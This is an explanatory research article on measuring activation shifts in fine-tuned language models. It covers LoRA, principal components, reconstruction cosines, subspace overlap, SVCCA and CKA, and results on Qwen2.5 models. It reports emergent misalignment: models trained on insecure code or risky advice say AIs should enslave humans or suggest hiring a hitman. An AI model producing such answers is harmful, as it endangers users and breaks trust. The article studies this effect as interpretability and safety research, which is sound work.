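# Comparing activation shifts on training and evaluation prompts after fine-tuning

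## What is an activation shift, and what puzzle is it used to study?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further to adapt it to a narrower job, such as writing code or answering medical questions. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, and therefore its activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. An activation shift is the fine-tuned model's activations on a text minus the original model's activations on the same text. Researchers compare these shifts across prompts to study why training on one narrow task can alter a model's answers to unrelated questions.

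The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one domain, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers in many others.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. The models discussed here are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of coordinates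 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Because the layers only add, a change that fine-tuning makes in layer 10 is still present in layer 30 unless some layer in between cancels it. The individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes sense to compare activations by angles and subspaces, which a rotation preserves, rather than coordinate by coordinate.

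### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and example answers. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an objective that sums over only the answer's tokens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which directly compares shifts on trained and untrained prompts, also excludes the user's messages from the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Training therefore does not directly reward changes in how the model processes the prompt, and any changes at the prompt's positions result from learning to produce the answers.

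Zhang and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the input to the matrix and h is its output. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 32 together hold about 262,000. The correction can change the output in at most r independent directions, but Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288.

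B starts at zero, so the fine-tuned model starts out identical to the original, and every later difference comes from the learned products BA. The correction applies to every input, including those outside the training domain, though the size of its effect depends on x.

### The shift itself

Write h(ℓ, j) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position j. The activation shift is

δ(ℓ, j) = h_fine-tuned(ℓ, j) − h_original(ℓ, j)

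with the same prompt going into both models. (Papers also call it an activation delta or activation difference.) The average of the shifts over a set of prompts is the mean shift. *Training prompts* are the user messages in the fine-tuning data, and *evaluation prompts* are user messages outside it, on which researchers test the model afterwards. Shifts on unrelated text need not be small or meaningless: *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took them on ordinary web text and could still recover the subject of the fine-tuning from them.

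The shift is measured over the prompt alone because both models process the same tokens there, so any difference in activations must come from the weights. If the measurement included the models' own responses to "I feel bored", and one suggested a walk while the other suggested trying expired medicines, the activations over those responses would differ even if the weights were identical, because the texts differ.

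Giving both models the same fixed answer would solve the same problem, but at least one of them may then be processing text it would rarely write. Measuring activations only on the prompt captures the state from which the answer begins, but the measurement stops just before the misbehaviour starts and misses anything that develops as the answer gets longer.

### One vector per prompt

A forty-token prompt has forty shifts at every layer, and prompts differ in length, so comparing them requires reducing each prompt to a single vector. Zhang and colleagues do this in two ways.

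One option is the shift at the last prompt token. The model predicts the first token of its answer from this position, and attention can bring information there from the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that the last position often holds the information most relevant to the next token. However, the shift at this position can miss information that stays at earlier positions, which later answer tokens can still reach through attention. Prompts also tend to end alike, with a question mark or the formatting that chat models put before an answer, so some of the similarity between two last-token shifts might come from the endings rather than the content.

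The other summary is the mean shift over all prompt tokens. It covers the whole prompt, but it can dilute a signal that only a few tokens carry. If five tokens out of fifty shift by a length of 10 in the same direction and the rest do not move, the mean shift has a length of only 1. In a real prompt, the other forty-five tokens also shift, in different directions, and their shifts can obscure this small contribution to the mean.

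### Principal components

With one vector per prompt, a thousand training prompts give a cloud of a thousand points. Principal components describe the shape of that cloud. To find them, one first subtracts the mean from every vector. The first principal component is the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

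Suppose the residual stream had only three coordinates and four training prompts gave these shifts:

- (4, 3, 1)
- (4, 3, −1)
- (4, −3, 1)
- (4, −3, −1)

The mean shift is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves plus or minus 3 in the second coordinate and plus or minus 1 in the third. The first principal component points along the second coordinate and accounts for 90% of the variance, and the second points along the third coordinate and accounts for the other 10%. Keeping only the mean and the first component gives (4, 3, 0) for the first prompt's shift, which is nearly right.

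The largest thing these four shifts have in common, the 4 in the first coordinate, is part of their mean, not a principal component. A comparison that used only the components would lose it, so Zhang and colleagues add the mean back when they try to rebuild an evaluation prompt's shift from the training prompts' shifts. In a real model, each component mixes very many coordinates, and they keep up to 128 components.

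### The puzzle

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a finding they first made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, where the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it said AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

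Betley and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on any code, or on the insecure code itself, was enough to cause the misalignment. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become similarly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's message explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes.

The educational control is the more informative of the two because the model learns to write the same code as in the original experiment, and only the request differs. The content of the answers therefore cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples, since adding a vulnerability to someone's code unasked looks malicious and supplying one on request does not. The control fits this hypothesis about what the model learns from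 the data, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

Betley and colleagues report that other groups produced the same effect without code, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect also appeared in a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and behave safely, so it does not depend on that training.

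The misalignment also varies across prompts. In one experiment, the training data were number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, with many numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Whatever mechanism spreads the bad behaviour to new prompts seems to have a stronger effect on prompts that resemble the training ones.

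Betley and colleagues call the cause an open question. One explanation they suggest is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens such a feature for code strengthens it everywhere.

Comparing shifts makes part of this puzzle measurable by testing whether fine-tuning moves activations on unrelated prompts in the same directions as on the training prompts. If the shift on "I feel bored" points roughly the same way as the shifts on the coding requests, the transfer has a counterpart inside the model before it begins to answer. If the shifts have nothing in common, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in something that starts only while the model is answering. Zhang and colleagues report moderate-to-high similarity, but this may not be surprising, since the same weight changes act on every prompt and could shift activations in similar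 ways whether or not the answers turn bad.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Several lines of research compare "directions" or "updates" in fine-tuned models. They address somewhat different questions, though their results often appear together as if they addressed the same one.

Like Zhang's group, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) **compare two sets of prompts on one fine-tuned model** in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. Their training data are harmless. For example, a model learns to recommend keeping research data, and then also recommends keeping the private data of an app's users, where that advice is wrong. They too subtract the original model's representation of a query from the fine-tuned model's, and check whether the shift is similar for training and evaluation queries.

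In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined whether different kinds of bad data lead to the same internal result. They fine-tuned one small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, and traced a misalignment direction in each of the three resulting models. They credit Soligo and colleagues with earlier finding similar directions across independently fine-tuned models.

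Such a convergence would be interesting, but activations on the evaluation prompts could still have shifted quite differently from those on the training prompts in each of the three models. Haseeb and Tahir also compute their direction within a single fine-tuned model, by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers. This is not an activation shift, which compares two models on the same text.

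One can also compare how training changed the weights rather than the activations. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) defines the update as the fine-tuned matrix minus the original one and measures how closely the main directions of two updates align. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that many different pairs of the LoRA matrices B and A have the same product, so comparing the B's or the A's number by number can mislead. It compares the subspaces they span instead.

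A related method uses gradients, which give the direction that training on a single example would push the weights. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) computes gradients for 400 insecure-code examples and 400 examples from the educational version. Each gradient is a vector of more than 26 million numbers, and the paper takes the cosine between every pair.

These measurements describe a change that is the same for every prompt, because a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all of them. The activation shift also depends on the prompt. In the LoRA formula, BA stays fixed while x varies, and when the rank is above one, the same BA can push two inputs in quite different directions. Checking whether it does requires running the prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning.

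## How is the overlap between two sets of activation shifts measured?

At each layer, the training prompts give one set of shift vectors and the evaluation prompts give another. The vectors cannot be compared pair by pair, because the sets usually differ in size and no training prompt corresponds to a particular evaluation prompt. Researchers instead summarise the training shifts by their mean, their principal components or both, and check how well the evaluation shifts fit that summary.

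Suppose a residual stream has only three coordinates. The training shifts have mean μ = (3, 0, 0) and one principal component worth keeping, v = (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning shifts the activations on one evaluation prompt by x = (2, 1, 2).

### Cosine with the mean training shift

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, μ) = ⟨x, μ⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

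The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Here the inner product is 2 × 3 = 6 and both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 6/9, or 0.667. Zhang and colleagues compute the cosine separately for each evaluation prompt.

Averaging the evaluation shifts before taking the cosine would give a different value, often a much higher one. If the training mean is (1, 0) and two evaluation prompts shift by (1, 3) and (1, −3), each shift has a cosine of only 0.316 with the training mean. Their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1. The cosine between two means can therefore be high even when the shifts on individual prompts point mostly in other directions.

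Taking cosines between shifts rather than between activations also matters, because the original activation can dominate the result. Suppose the original activation is (100, 0) and two fine-tunes move it to (100, 1) and (100, −1). The shifts are exact opposites, but the cosine between the new activations is 0.9998. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) faced a version of this problem in *IA2* when they compared models adapted in different ways. They measured the cosine between activations token by token, noted that the unchanged base weights strongly influence it, and turned to the LoRA weights to isolate what training had changed. Subtracting the original activations also isolates the change, and it keeps the comparison tied to particular prompts.

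### Reconstruction cosine

The mean is a crude summary if the training prompts shift in several different ways. The reconstruction cosine also makes use of the directions in which the training shifts vary. Zhang and colleagues compute it as follows, with the numbers here from the three-coordinate example:

1. Subtract the training mean from the evaluation shift: (2, 1, 2) − (3, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 2).
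2. Keep only the part that lies along the top k training components. With the single component (0, 1, 0), that leaves (0, 1, 0).
3. Add the training mean back, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = (3, 1, 0).
4. Take the cosine between the reconstruction and the true shift: 7 / (3 × √10) = 0.738.

With k = 0, step 2 contributes nothing, so the reconstruction is the training mean and the result is 0.667 again. Adding the component raises this by only 0.071, to 0.738. A reported reconstruction cosine of 0.8 therefore doesn't show by itself that the principal components matter, since the mean alone might give 0.75.

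The word "reconstruction" can mislead a bit. If P stands for projection onto the k components, the steps above amount to

x̂ = Px + (μ − Pμ)

The reconstruction copies the part of the evaluation shift that lies in the training subspace and fills in the rest from the training mean. In the example, the 1 in the second coordinate comes from x, and the 3 and the 0 come from μ. The training data determine which directions are available, but the evaluation shift determines how far to go along each one. The reconstruction is therefore a test of fit, whereas a prediction would have to estimate those distances without using the evaluation prompt's shift.

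### Projection fraction

The projection fraction leaves out step 3. It is the length of what remains after step 2 divided by the length of the centred vector from step 1:

projection fraction = ‖P(x − μ)‖ / ‖x − μ‖

The projection fraction for the example is 1/√6, or 0.408, much lower than the reconstruction cosine of 0.738 for the same prompt and component. The reconstruction cosine is higher because the reconstruction includes the mean. The projection fraction measures only the prompt's departure from the mean, and most of that departure, the −1 and the 2, lies outside the subspace.

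If the mean is zero, the two measures are equal, because the reconstruction is then Px and the cosine between x and Px is ‖Px‖ / ‖x‖. This ratio is never negative, so neither measure can be negative in that case.

Zhang and colleagues compute the reconstruction cosine on activation shifts, but they compute the projection fraction on activations from before the narrow fine-tuning, using components fitted to the training prompts' activations. Their projection fraction therefore measures how similarly the original model processed the training and evaluation prompts.

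Some papers report the squared version. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines an energy-kept ratio for weight updates, which is the squared size of the projected update divided by the squared size of the whole update. Squaring turns 0.408 into 0.167, so readers need to check which version each paper uses when comparing numbers.

### Subspace overlap

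The three measures so far take one evaluation prompt at a time. One can also summarise the evaluation shifts by their own top k components and compare the two subspaces. Put the k training components side by side as the columns of a matrix U and the k evaluation components as the columns of V, all of unit length and at right angles to one another within each matrix. Then

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²_F / k

The entries of UᵀV are the cosines between each training component and each evaluation component. The squared Frobenius norm (‖·‖²_F) sums their squares. The overlap score ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones.

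Principal angles give the formula a geometric meaning. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in the first subspace and a direction in the second. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already chosen, until there are k angles. Their cosines are the singular values of UᵀV, and the overlap is the average of the squared cosines.

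The plane spanned by the coordinate directions e₁ and e₂ shares e₁ with the plane spanned by e₁ and e₃, so the first principal angle between them is 0°. The second is the angle between e₂ and e₃, which is 90°. The squared cosines are 1 and 0, and the overlap is their mean, 0.5. If the second angle were 60° instead, the squared cosines would be 1 and 0.25, and the overlap would be 0.625.

An overlap score should be compared with the value expected by chance, which is k/d for two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. For two random planes in three dimensions, the expected overlap is 2/3, so a score of 0.5 is below chance. It is also the lowest possible score, because any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space meet in a line. In a residual stream with thousands of coordinates, the chance value is far lower for modest k, but the comparison is still necessary.

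The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed across directions. Two planes in a four-dimensional space can have principal angles of 0° and 90°, so that they share one direction and are orthogonal in the other, or 45° and 45°, so that they share no direction. The overlap is 0.5 in both cases. The average also weights each direction equally, however little the shifts vary along it. If one component carries 90% of the variance and nine others share the remaining 10%, the overlap can be as low as about 0.1 when the strong component matches perfectly but the nine weak ones don't match.

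Hu and colleagues brought this measure into the fine-tuning literature in their 2021 LoRA paper, where they used it to compare adapters (the learned low-rank corrections) of different ranks. They took the top i directions from one adapter and the top j from the other, and divided the overlap by the smaller of i and j. In the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter shared their top direction with a similarity above 0.5, while the other directions did not overlap much. They suggested that the remaining directions might be mostly noise, and took this as a reason why a rank of one could work so well.

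*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* uses the same formula and credits it to Zhu and Knyazev (2013). *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) derives it from canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method that is also the basis of SVCCA.

Two updates can overlap and still have a cosine of 0. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) lie in the same plane but have a cosine of 0. LoRA weight updates can also have low cosines because each adapter begins from its own random A matrix. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and found an average cosine of 0.0066 between pairs of updates. They calculate that even two adapters driven by identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018, so they warn that a small cosine does not by itself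 show that two adapters learned different things. This problem does not arise when comparing one fine-tuned model's activation shifts on two prompts, because both prompts pass through the same A and B.

### Choosing k

All the measures except the plain cosine depend on how many components, k, are used. The simplest option is to fix the number. Zhang and colleagues compute the reconstruction cosine for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and plot the whole curve. The other option is to fix a share of the variance and use as many components as are needed to explain it. They report one version of the projection fraction with k = 128 and another labelled k = 0.95, which by the usual convention means enough components to explain 95% of the variance.

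For the four training shifts from the earlier example, (4, ±3, ±1), the directions kept depend on both the threshold and whether the mean is subtracted. After subtracting the mean, the second coordinate holds 90% of the variance and the third holds 10%, so a 90% threshold keeps only the second and a 95% threshold keeps both. Without subtracting the mean, the first coordinate holds 62% of the total squared length and the second holds 35%, so a 90% threshold keeps these two.

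Ponkshe and colleagues build the threshold into their measure, which they call mode subspace overlap. For each of the two matrices they compare, they keep the smallest number of singular directions that holds a chosen share η of the energy, meaning the sum of the squared singular values. The two numbers, k_V and k_W, need not be equal:

MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖²_F / min(k_V, k_W)

Here the columns of Q_V and Q_W are the directions kept on each side. They apply the measure to weight updates and to activations, comparing activations on mathematics prompts with those on harmful prompts. Their definition does not subtract the mean. Activations often share a large mean, so the top direction on both sides could be little more than that mean, and the overlap at a low threshold would then be high simply because the mean is shared.

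Dividing by the smaller number of directions gives a full score to a subspace contained in a larger one. If one set of vectors needs a single direction and the other needs a hundred, the overlap is 1 whenever the single direction lies in the span of the hundred. The measure is therefore fine for checking whether the evaluation shifts stay within the subspace of the training shifts, but poor for showing that the two sets vary in the same ways. The expected overlap for random subspaces is max(k_V, k_W)/d, so it grows with the dimension of the larger subspace.

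A fixed share of energy can also correspond to very different numbers of directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how many directions hold 90% of the energy of a weight update in the small model SmolLM2-360M. The number was 43% of the maximum possible after training on Python code, 28% after training on text with its words in scrambled order, and 66% for pure noise. If activation shifts behave similarly, the overlap expected by chance will differ between datasets at the same threshold, so raw overlaps will not be directly comparable. Using a fixed number of directions, k, avoids this but cuts off real structure in one dataset and includes noise in another.

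Raising k, the number of principal components, never increases the distance between an evaluation shift and its reconstruction, and never lowers the projection fraction. Once the components span the whole space, every evaluation shift is reconstructed exactly and every overlap is 1, whatever the fine-tuning did. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) makes the same point about the Grassmann distance, a related distance between subspaces. That distance is zero for any two square matrices of full rank, so it is useful only for matrices of lower rank, such as LoRA updates. In practice, k is also limited by the number of training prompts, since n prompts have at most n − 1 principal components.

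This is a good reason to look at the whole curve over k. If the curve is already high at k = 0 or 1, a few strong directions account for most of the similarity. A slow climb all the way to k = 128 is harder to interpret, because even a random subspace captures more of every vector as it grows.

### Sign and size

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same line, and software may return either one. Any measure that compares only subspaces therefore gives the same value whether fine-tuning shifts the activations on two sets of prompts in the same direction or in opposite directions along the same lines.

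Ponkshe and colleagues take the weight update that turns a base model into an aligned one and reverse its sign. They treat the result as a harmful update, since it would undo the alignment, and measure how much it overlaps with the update from harmful fine-tuning to compare two harmful directions. But the reversed update spans exactly the same subspace as the original, so reversing the sign doesn't change the overlap. Their result may well show which directions the updates use, but it can't show whether they push the model towards alignment or away from it.

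The reconstruction cosine does a little better because it includes the mean, which has a sign. How much this helps depends on k. Suppose the training shifts also vary in length along their mean, so that (1, 0, 0) becomes a second component. The table gives the measures for the original evaluation shift, for one ten times as long, and for its exact opposite.

| Evaluation shift | Cosine with mean | Reconstruction cosine, k = 1 | Reconstruction cosine, k = 2 | Projection fraction, k = 1 | Projection fraction, k = 2 |
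|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.408 | 0.577 |
| (20, 10, 20) | 0.667 | 0.511 | 0.745 | 0.356 | 0.702 |
| (−2, −1, −2) | −0.667 | −0.527 | 0.745 | 0.183 | 0.931 |

The reversed shift correctly gets a negative reconstruction cosine with one component, but with two it gets 0.745, the same as the original. This happens because the second component lies along the mean, so the reconstruction can cancel the mean and point in the opposite direction. The projection fraction is higher for the reversed shift (0.931) than for the original (0.577), because the reversed shift is far from the training mean and nearly all of that distance is along the components. In a real model, the mean will probably lie only partly within the components, so the effect should be weaker, but it tends to grow with k. The plain cosine with the mean does not have this weakness, so it is worth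 reporting alongside the reconstruction cosine, as Zhang and colleagues do.

The plain cosine ignores length. An evaluation shift of length 0.01 and one of length 10 can both have a cosine of 1 with the training mean, though only the second seems likely to change what the model writes. The reconstruction cosine ignores length only in its last step. Because the procedure begins by subtracting a training mean of fixed size, a longer evaluation shift in the same direction can get a different score, as the drop from 0.738 to 0.511 in the table shows. In the row containing 0.511, the cosine goes from 0.667 with no components to 0.511 with one and 0.745 with two, so adding a component can lower the cosine even though it never increases the distance. None of these numbers replaces reporting the shifts' lengths.

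### SVCCA and CKA

Two older measures of similarity between networks quantify something different from the measures above, although they often appear in the same discussions and their names make them sound interchangeable.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares networks trained from different random starting points, whose coordinates don't correspond. Coordinate 7 in one network might have the same role as coordinate 300 in the other, or as a mixture of fifty coordinates. The paper therefore represents each neuron as the vector of its outputs on a fixed list of m inputs, and each layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span.

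SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first uses a singular value decomposition to keep the directions that hold 99% of the variance in each of two layers. It then finds the linear combination of the first layer's directions and the linear combination of the second's whose outputs correlate most strongly over the inputs, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. The average of their squares would have the same form as the subspace overlap above, but SVCCA's subspaces consist of patterns over prompts, while the subspaces of shifts consist of directions in the residual stream.

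Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, came two years later, when Kornblith and colleagues introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X and Y hold two models' activations on the same prompts, one row per prompt, with the average row subtracted from each. With the simplest choice of kernel,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

An equivalent calculation uses the matrix XXᵀ, which holds the inner product for every pair of prompts in the first model, and YYᵀ, which holds the same for the second. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine between these two matrices. CKA is high if the same prompts are close together and the same prompts are far apart in both models.

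Nothing in those tables records which way the vectors point. Suppose two fine-tuned models shift four prompts as follows:

- first model: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0)
- second model: (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2), (0, −2)

The two shifts are at right angles on every prompt, so their cosine is 0, and the overlap between the two one-dimensional subspaces is also 0. But the inner products between prompts are the same in both models, so CKA is 1. SVCCA is also 1, because the single pattern over the four prompts is the same in both.

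Both measures are invariant to rotation, so rotating one set of vectors does not change the result. Cosines and subspace overlaps stay the same only if both sets are rotated together. Ignoring a rotation of one set makes sense when comparing two networks that share only their task. But a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original and keeps the same coordinates, so the direction in which its activations moved is informative, and the two rotation-invariant measures discard it.

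SVCCA can discard more than this, though accounts differ on how much. Canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches a low-variance direction until it has the most variance. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) attributes the same invariance to SVCCA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists SVCCA as invariant only to rotations and reflections, uniform rescaling, and translation. The survey seems right about the full SVCCA procedure, because its first step keeps or drops directions according to their variance, and stretching one direction can change which ones are kept.

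*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that a good measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear transformations, and proves that measures with this invariance cannot give meaningful results when the vectors have more dimensions than there are data points. For example, with 320 prompts and several thousand coordinates, linear combinations of each model's coordinates can normally produce any centred pattern over the prompts, so canonical correlation analysis finds a perfect match between any two models. CKA avoids this by giving more weight to directions with more variance.

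CKA is still used to study fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting, defines it along with a variant that counts only pairs of prompts that are near neighbours in both models. This is a sensible way to test whether training has rearranged a model's representations, but it leaves out the mean shift. If fine-tuning added the same vector to the activations on every prompt, subtracting the average row would remove that vector, and the CKA between the original and fine-tuned models would be 1, the same as with no fine-tuning. The cosine between training and evaluation shifts would also be 1, but that value would mean that fine-tuning had moved the activations on every prompt in the same direction.

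Neither SVCCA nor CKA can compare training prompts with evaluation prompts in any case, because both need the same inputs on each side.

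## What was found when shifts on training and evaluation prompts were compared directly?

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in a June 2026 paper for a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They found that the shifts on evaluation prompts lie largely along the directions of the shifts on training prompts. The match is closer in the middle of the model than at its last layer. It is also closer for evaluation prompts that the original model represented much like the training prompts.

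### Models, data and questions

Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a general chat model and a programming version labelled Coder. Their procedure was similar to that of Betley and colleagues. They compared shifts in three combinations of model, training data and evaluation prompts.

| Model | Training data | Evaluation prompts |
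|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | risky financial advice | 1,414 general user questions |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | risky financial advice | 320 harmfulness questions |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | insecure code | 320 harmfulness questions |

The insecure code dataset comes from Betley and colleagues. The financial advice dataset is one of three from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Small models trained on those datasets gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. The general user questions are synthetic. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates but kept a few ambiguous requests, such as "Review this draft" with no draft attached, because they wanted diverse activations.

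The last two combinations differ only in the training data, so any difference between their results must come from the data or from chance variation between training runs. The first two differ in both the model and the questions, so if shifts were more similar in one of them, it would be unclear whether the Coder model or the harmfulness questions were responsible.

The fine-tuned models also seem to differ a lot in how misaligned they are. Elsewhere in the paper, a language model scores their answers to 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment experiments, from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). After training on risky financial advice, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged about 48 across runs with various learning-rate schedules. The Coder model averaged about 93 after training on insecure code, down from nearly 100 before. Because the two models were different before fine-tuning, the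 gap doesn't isolate the effect of the datasets. Still, the shift comparison covers one model that became harmful on many questions and one that changed only mildly on most of them.

Zhang and colleagues measured the shifts at layer 32 and at layer 64, the last layer of both models. They computed the reconstruction cosine for both last-token and token-mean shifts.

### How closely the evaluation shifts fit

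At the last prompt token, the average reconstruction cosine rises steadily with the number of training components, k, and reaches about 0.7 to 0.9 at k = 128. It is consistently higher at layer 32 than at layer 64.

At a cosine of 0.9, the upper end of the range, the reconstruction fits the true shift closely. The angle between them is about 26 degrees, and even with the reconstruction scaled to the best possible length, 19% of the true shift's squared length would remain unexplained. At 0.7, the lower end, the angle is about 46 degrees and the unexplained share is 51%.

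Still, 128 directions are few compared with the 5,120 coordinates of the residual stream in these models. If they were drawn at random, they would capture on average 2.5% of a vector's squared length, a cosine of about 0.16. The directions in which the training shifts vary therefore capture the evaluation shifts much better than random ones would. But even a value of 0.9 measures only fit and doesn't show how well the training prompts alone could predict the shift.

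The fit improves steadily as more components are added. If fine-tuning had added the same vector to the activations on every prompt, the mean training shift would already match every evaluation shift, and the curve would be flat at 1. At least at the last token, the evaluation shifts seem to share a fairly large set of directions with the training shifts, in proportions that vary from prompt to prompt.

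It is harder to tell how much of the fit comes from the mean alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing the plain cosine between each evaluation shift and the mean training shift, but they report those values only in box plots, with no figures in the text. They describe the plain cosines and the reconstructions together as "moderate-to-high", so the 0.7 to 0.9 range doesn't necessarily apply to the plain cosines, which could be much lower.

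The average curves also combine the three combinations of model, data and question, which the box plots show separately. This matters because the finance and insecure-code models differ in how misaligned they are. If the evaluation shifts fit equally well in both, then a good fit is compatible with both mild and severe misalignment, and something else, such as the length or exact direction of the shifts, must account for the difference in behaviour.

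### Why layer 64 might differ

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference between the layers. It may arise because the last layer's output goes almost directly into the calculation of the next token's probabilities, so at the end of a prompt it depends heavily on how the answer is about to begin. A fine-tuned model might start one answer with "Put", another with "You" and a third with "Honestly". The shifts at layer 64 would then partly reflect which opening words became more or less likely, and these vary from question to question. Activations in the middle of the model are less closely tied to any particular word.

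The layers in between could also make the shifts diverge. After layer 32, the change passes through another 32 layers of attention and MLPs, and their effect on it can depend on the rest of the prompt. Two prompts with almost the same shift at layer 32 could therefore have quite different shifts by layer 64. Both accounts fit the result, and two layers are too few to distinguish between them. Measuring the similarity at every layer would help, since a gradual decline would support the second account and a sudden drop near the end would support the first.

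### Which token is the last one?

In a chat model, formatting tokens separate the user's last word from the start of the answer. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues say the activations come from "tokens before the response generation/turn". This could mean either the last word or punctuation mark of the user's message or the final formatting token.

The choice of token position could affect the similarity. The final formatting token is the same in every chat prompt, so activations there can differ between prompts only through what attention brings in from earlier tokens. That position also seems to carry information about the assistant in general. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to examine the marker that opens every assistant message. The most active feature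 there responds most strongly to instructional and explanatory web pages, and the researchers found it reminiscent of ChatGPT's default tone.

If fine-tuning weakened a similar feature in Qwen, activations at the opening marker would shift in the same direction on a question about pensions, a question about poetry and a request for code. This shared shift would be real and quite possibly matter for misalignment, but it would reflect how the model is about to answer more than what the user asked. At the last word of the user's message, the prompt's content and punctuation would probably matter more.

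### Which evaluation prompts fit best

Some evaluation shifts fit the training directions much better than others. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the fit depends on how similar the model's activations on the evaluation and training prompts were before fine-tuning. To test this, they compared the projection fraction of each evaluation prompt's original activation on the training prompts' components with the reconstruction cosine of its shift.

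At the last token, shifts are reconstructed better on prompts with a higher projection fraction. As the projection fraction increases, reconstruction quality rises quickly at first and then levels off. Some levelling off is expected, since the reconstruction cosine can't go above 1.

To measure how strong the relationship is, they fitted such a curve in each of the three combinations and averaged R², the percentage of the variation between prompts that the curve accounts for. As a control, they repeated the procedure with projections onto the same number of random vectors.

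| Layer | k | Last token, training components | Last token, random vectors | Token mean, training components | Token mean, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 72.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 5.6% |
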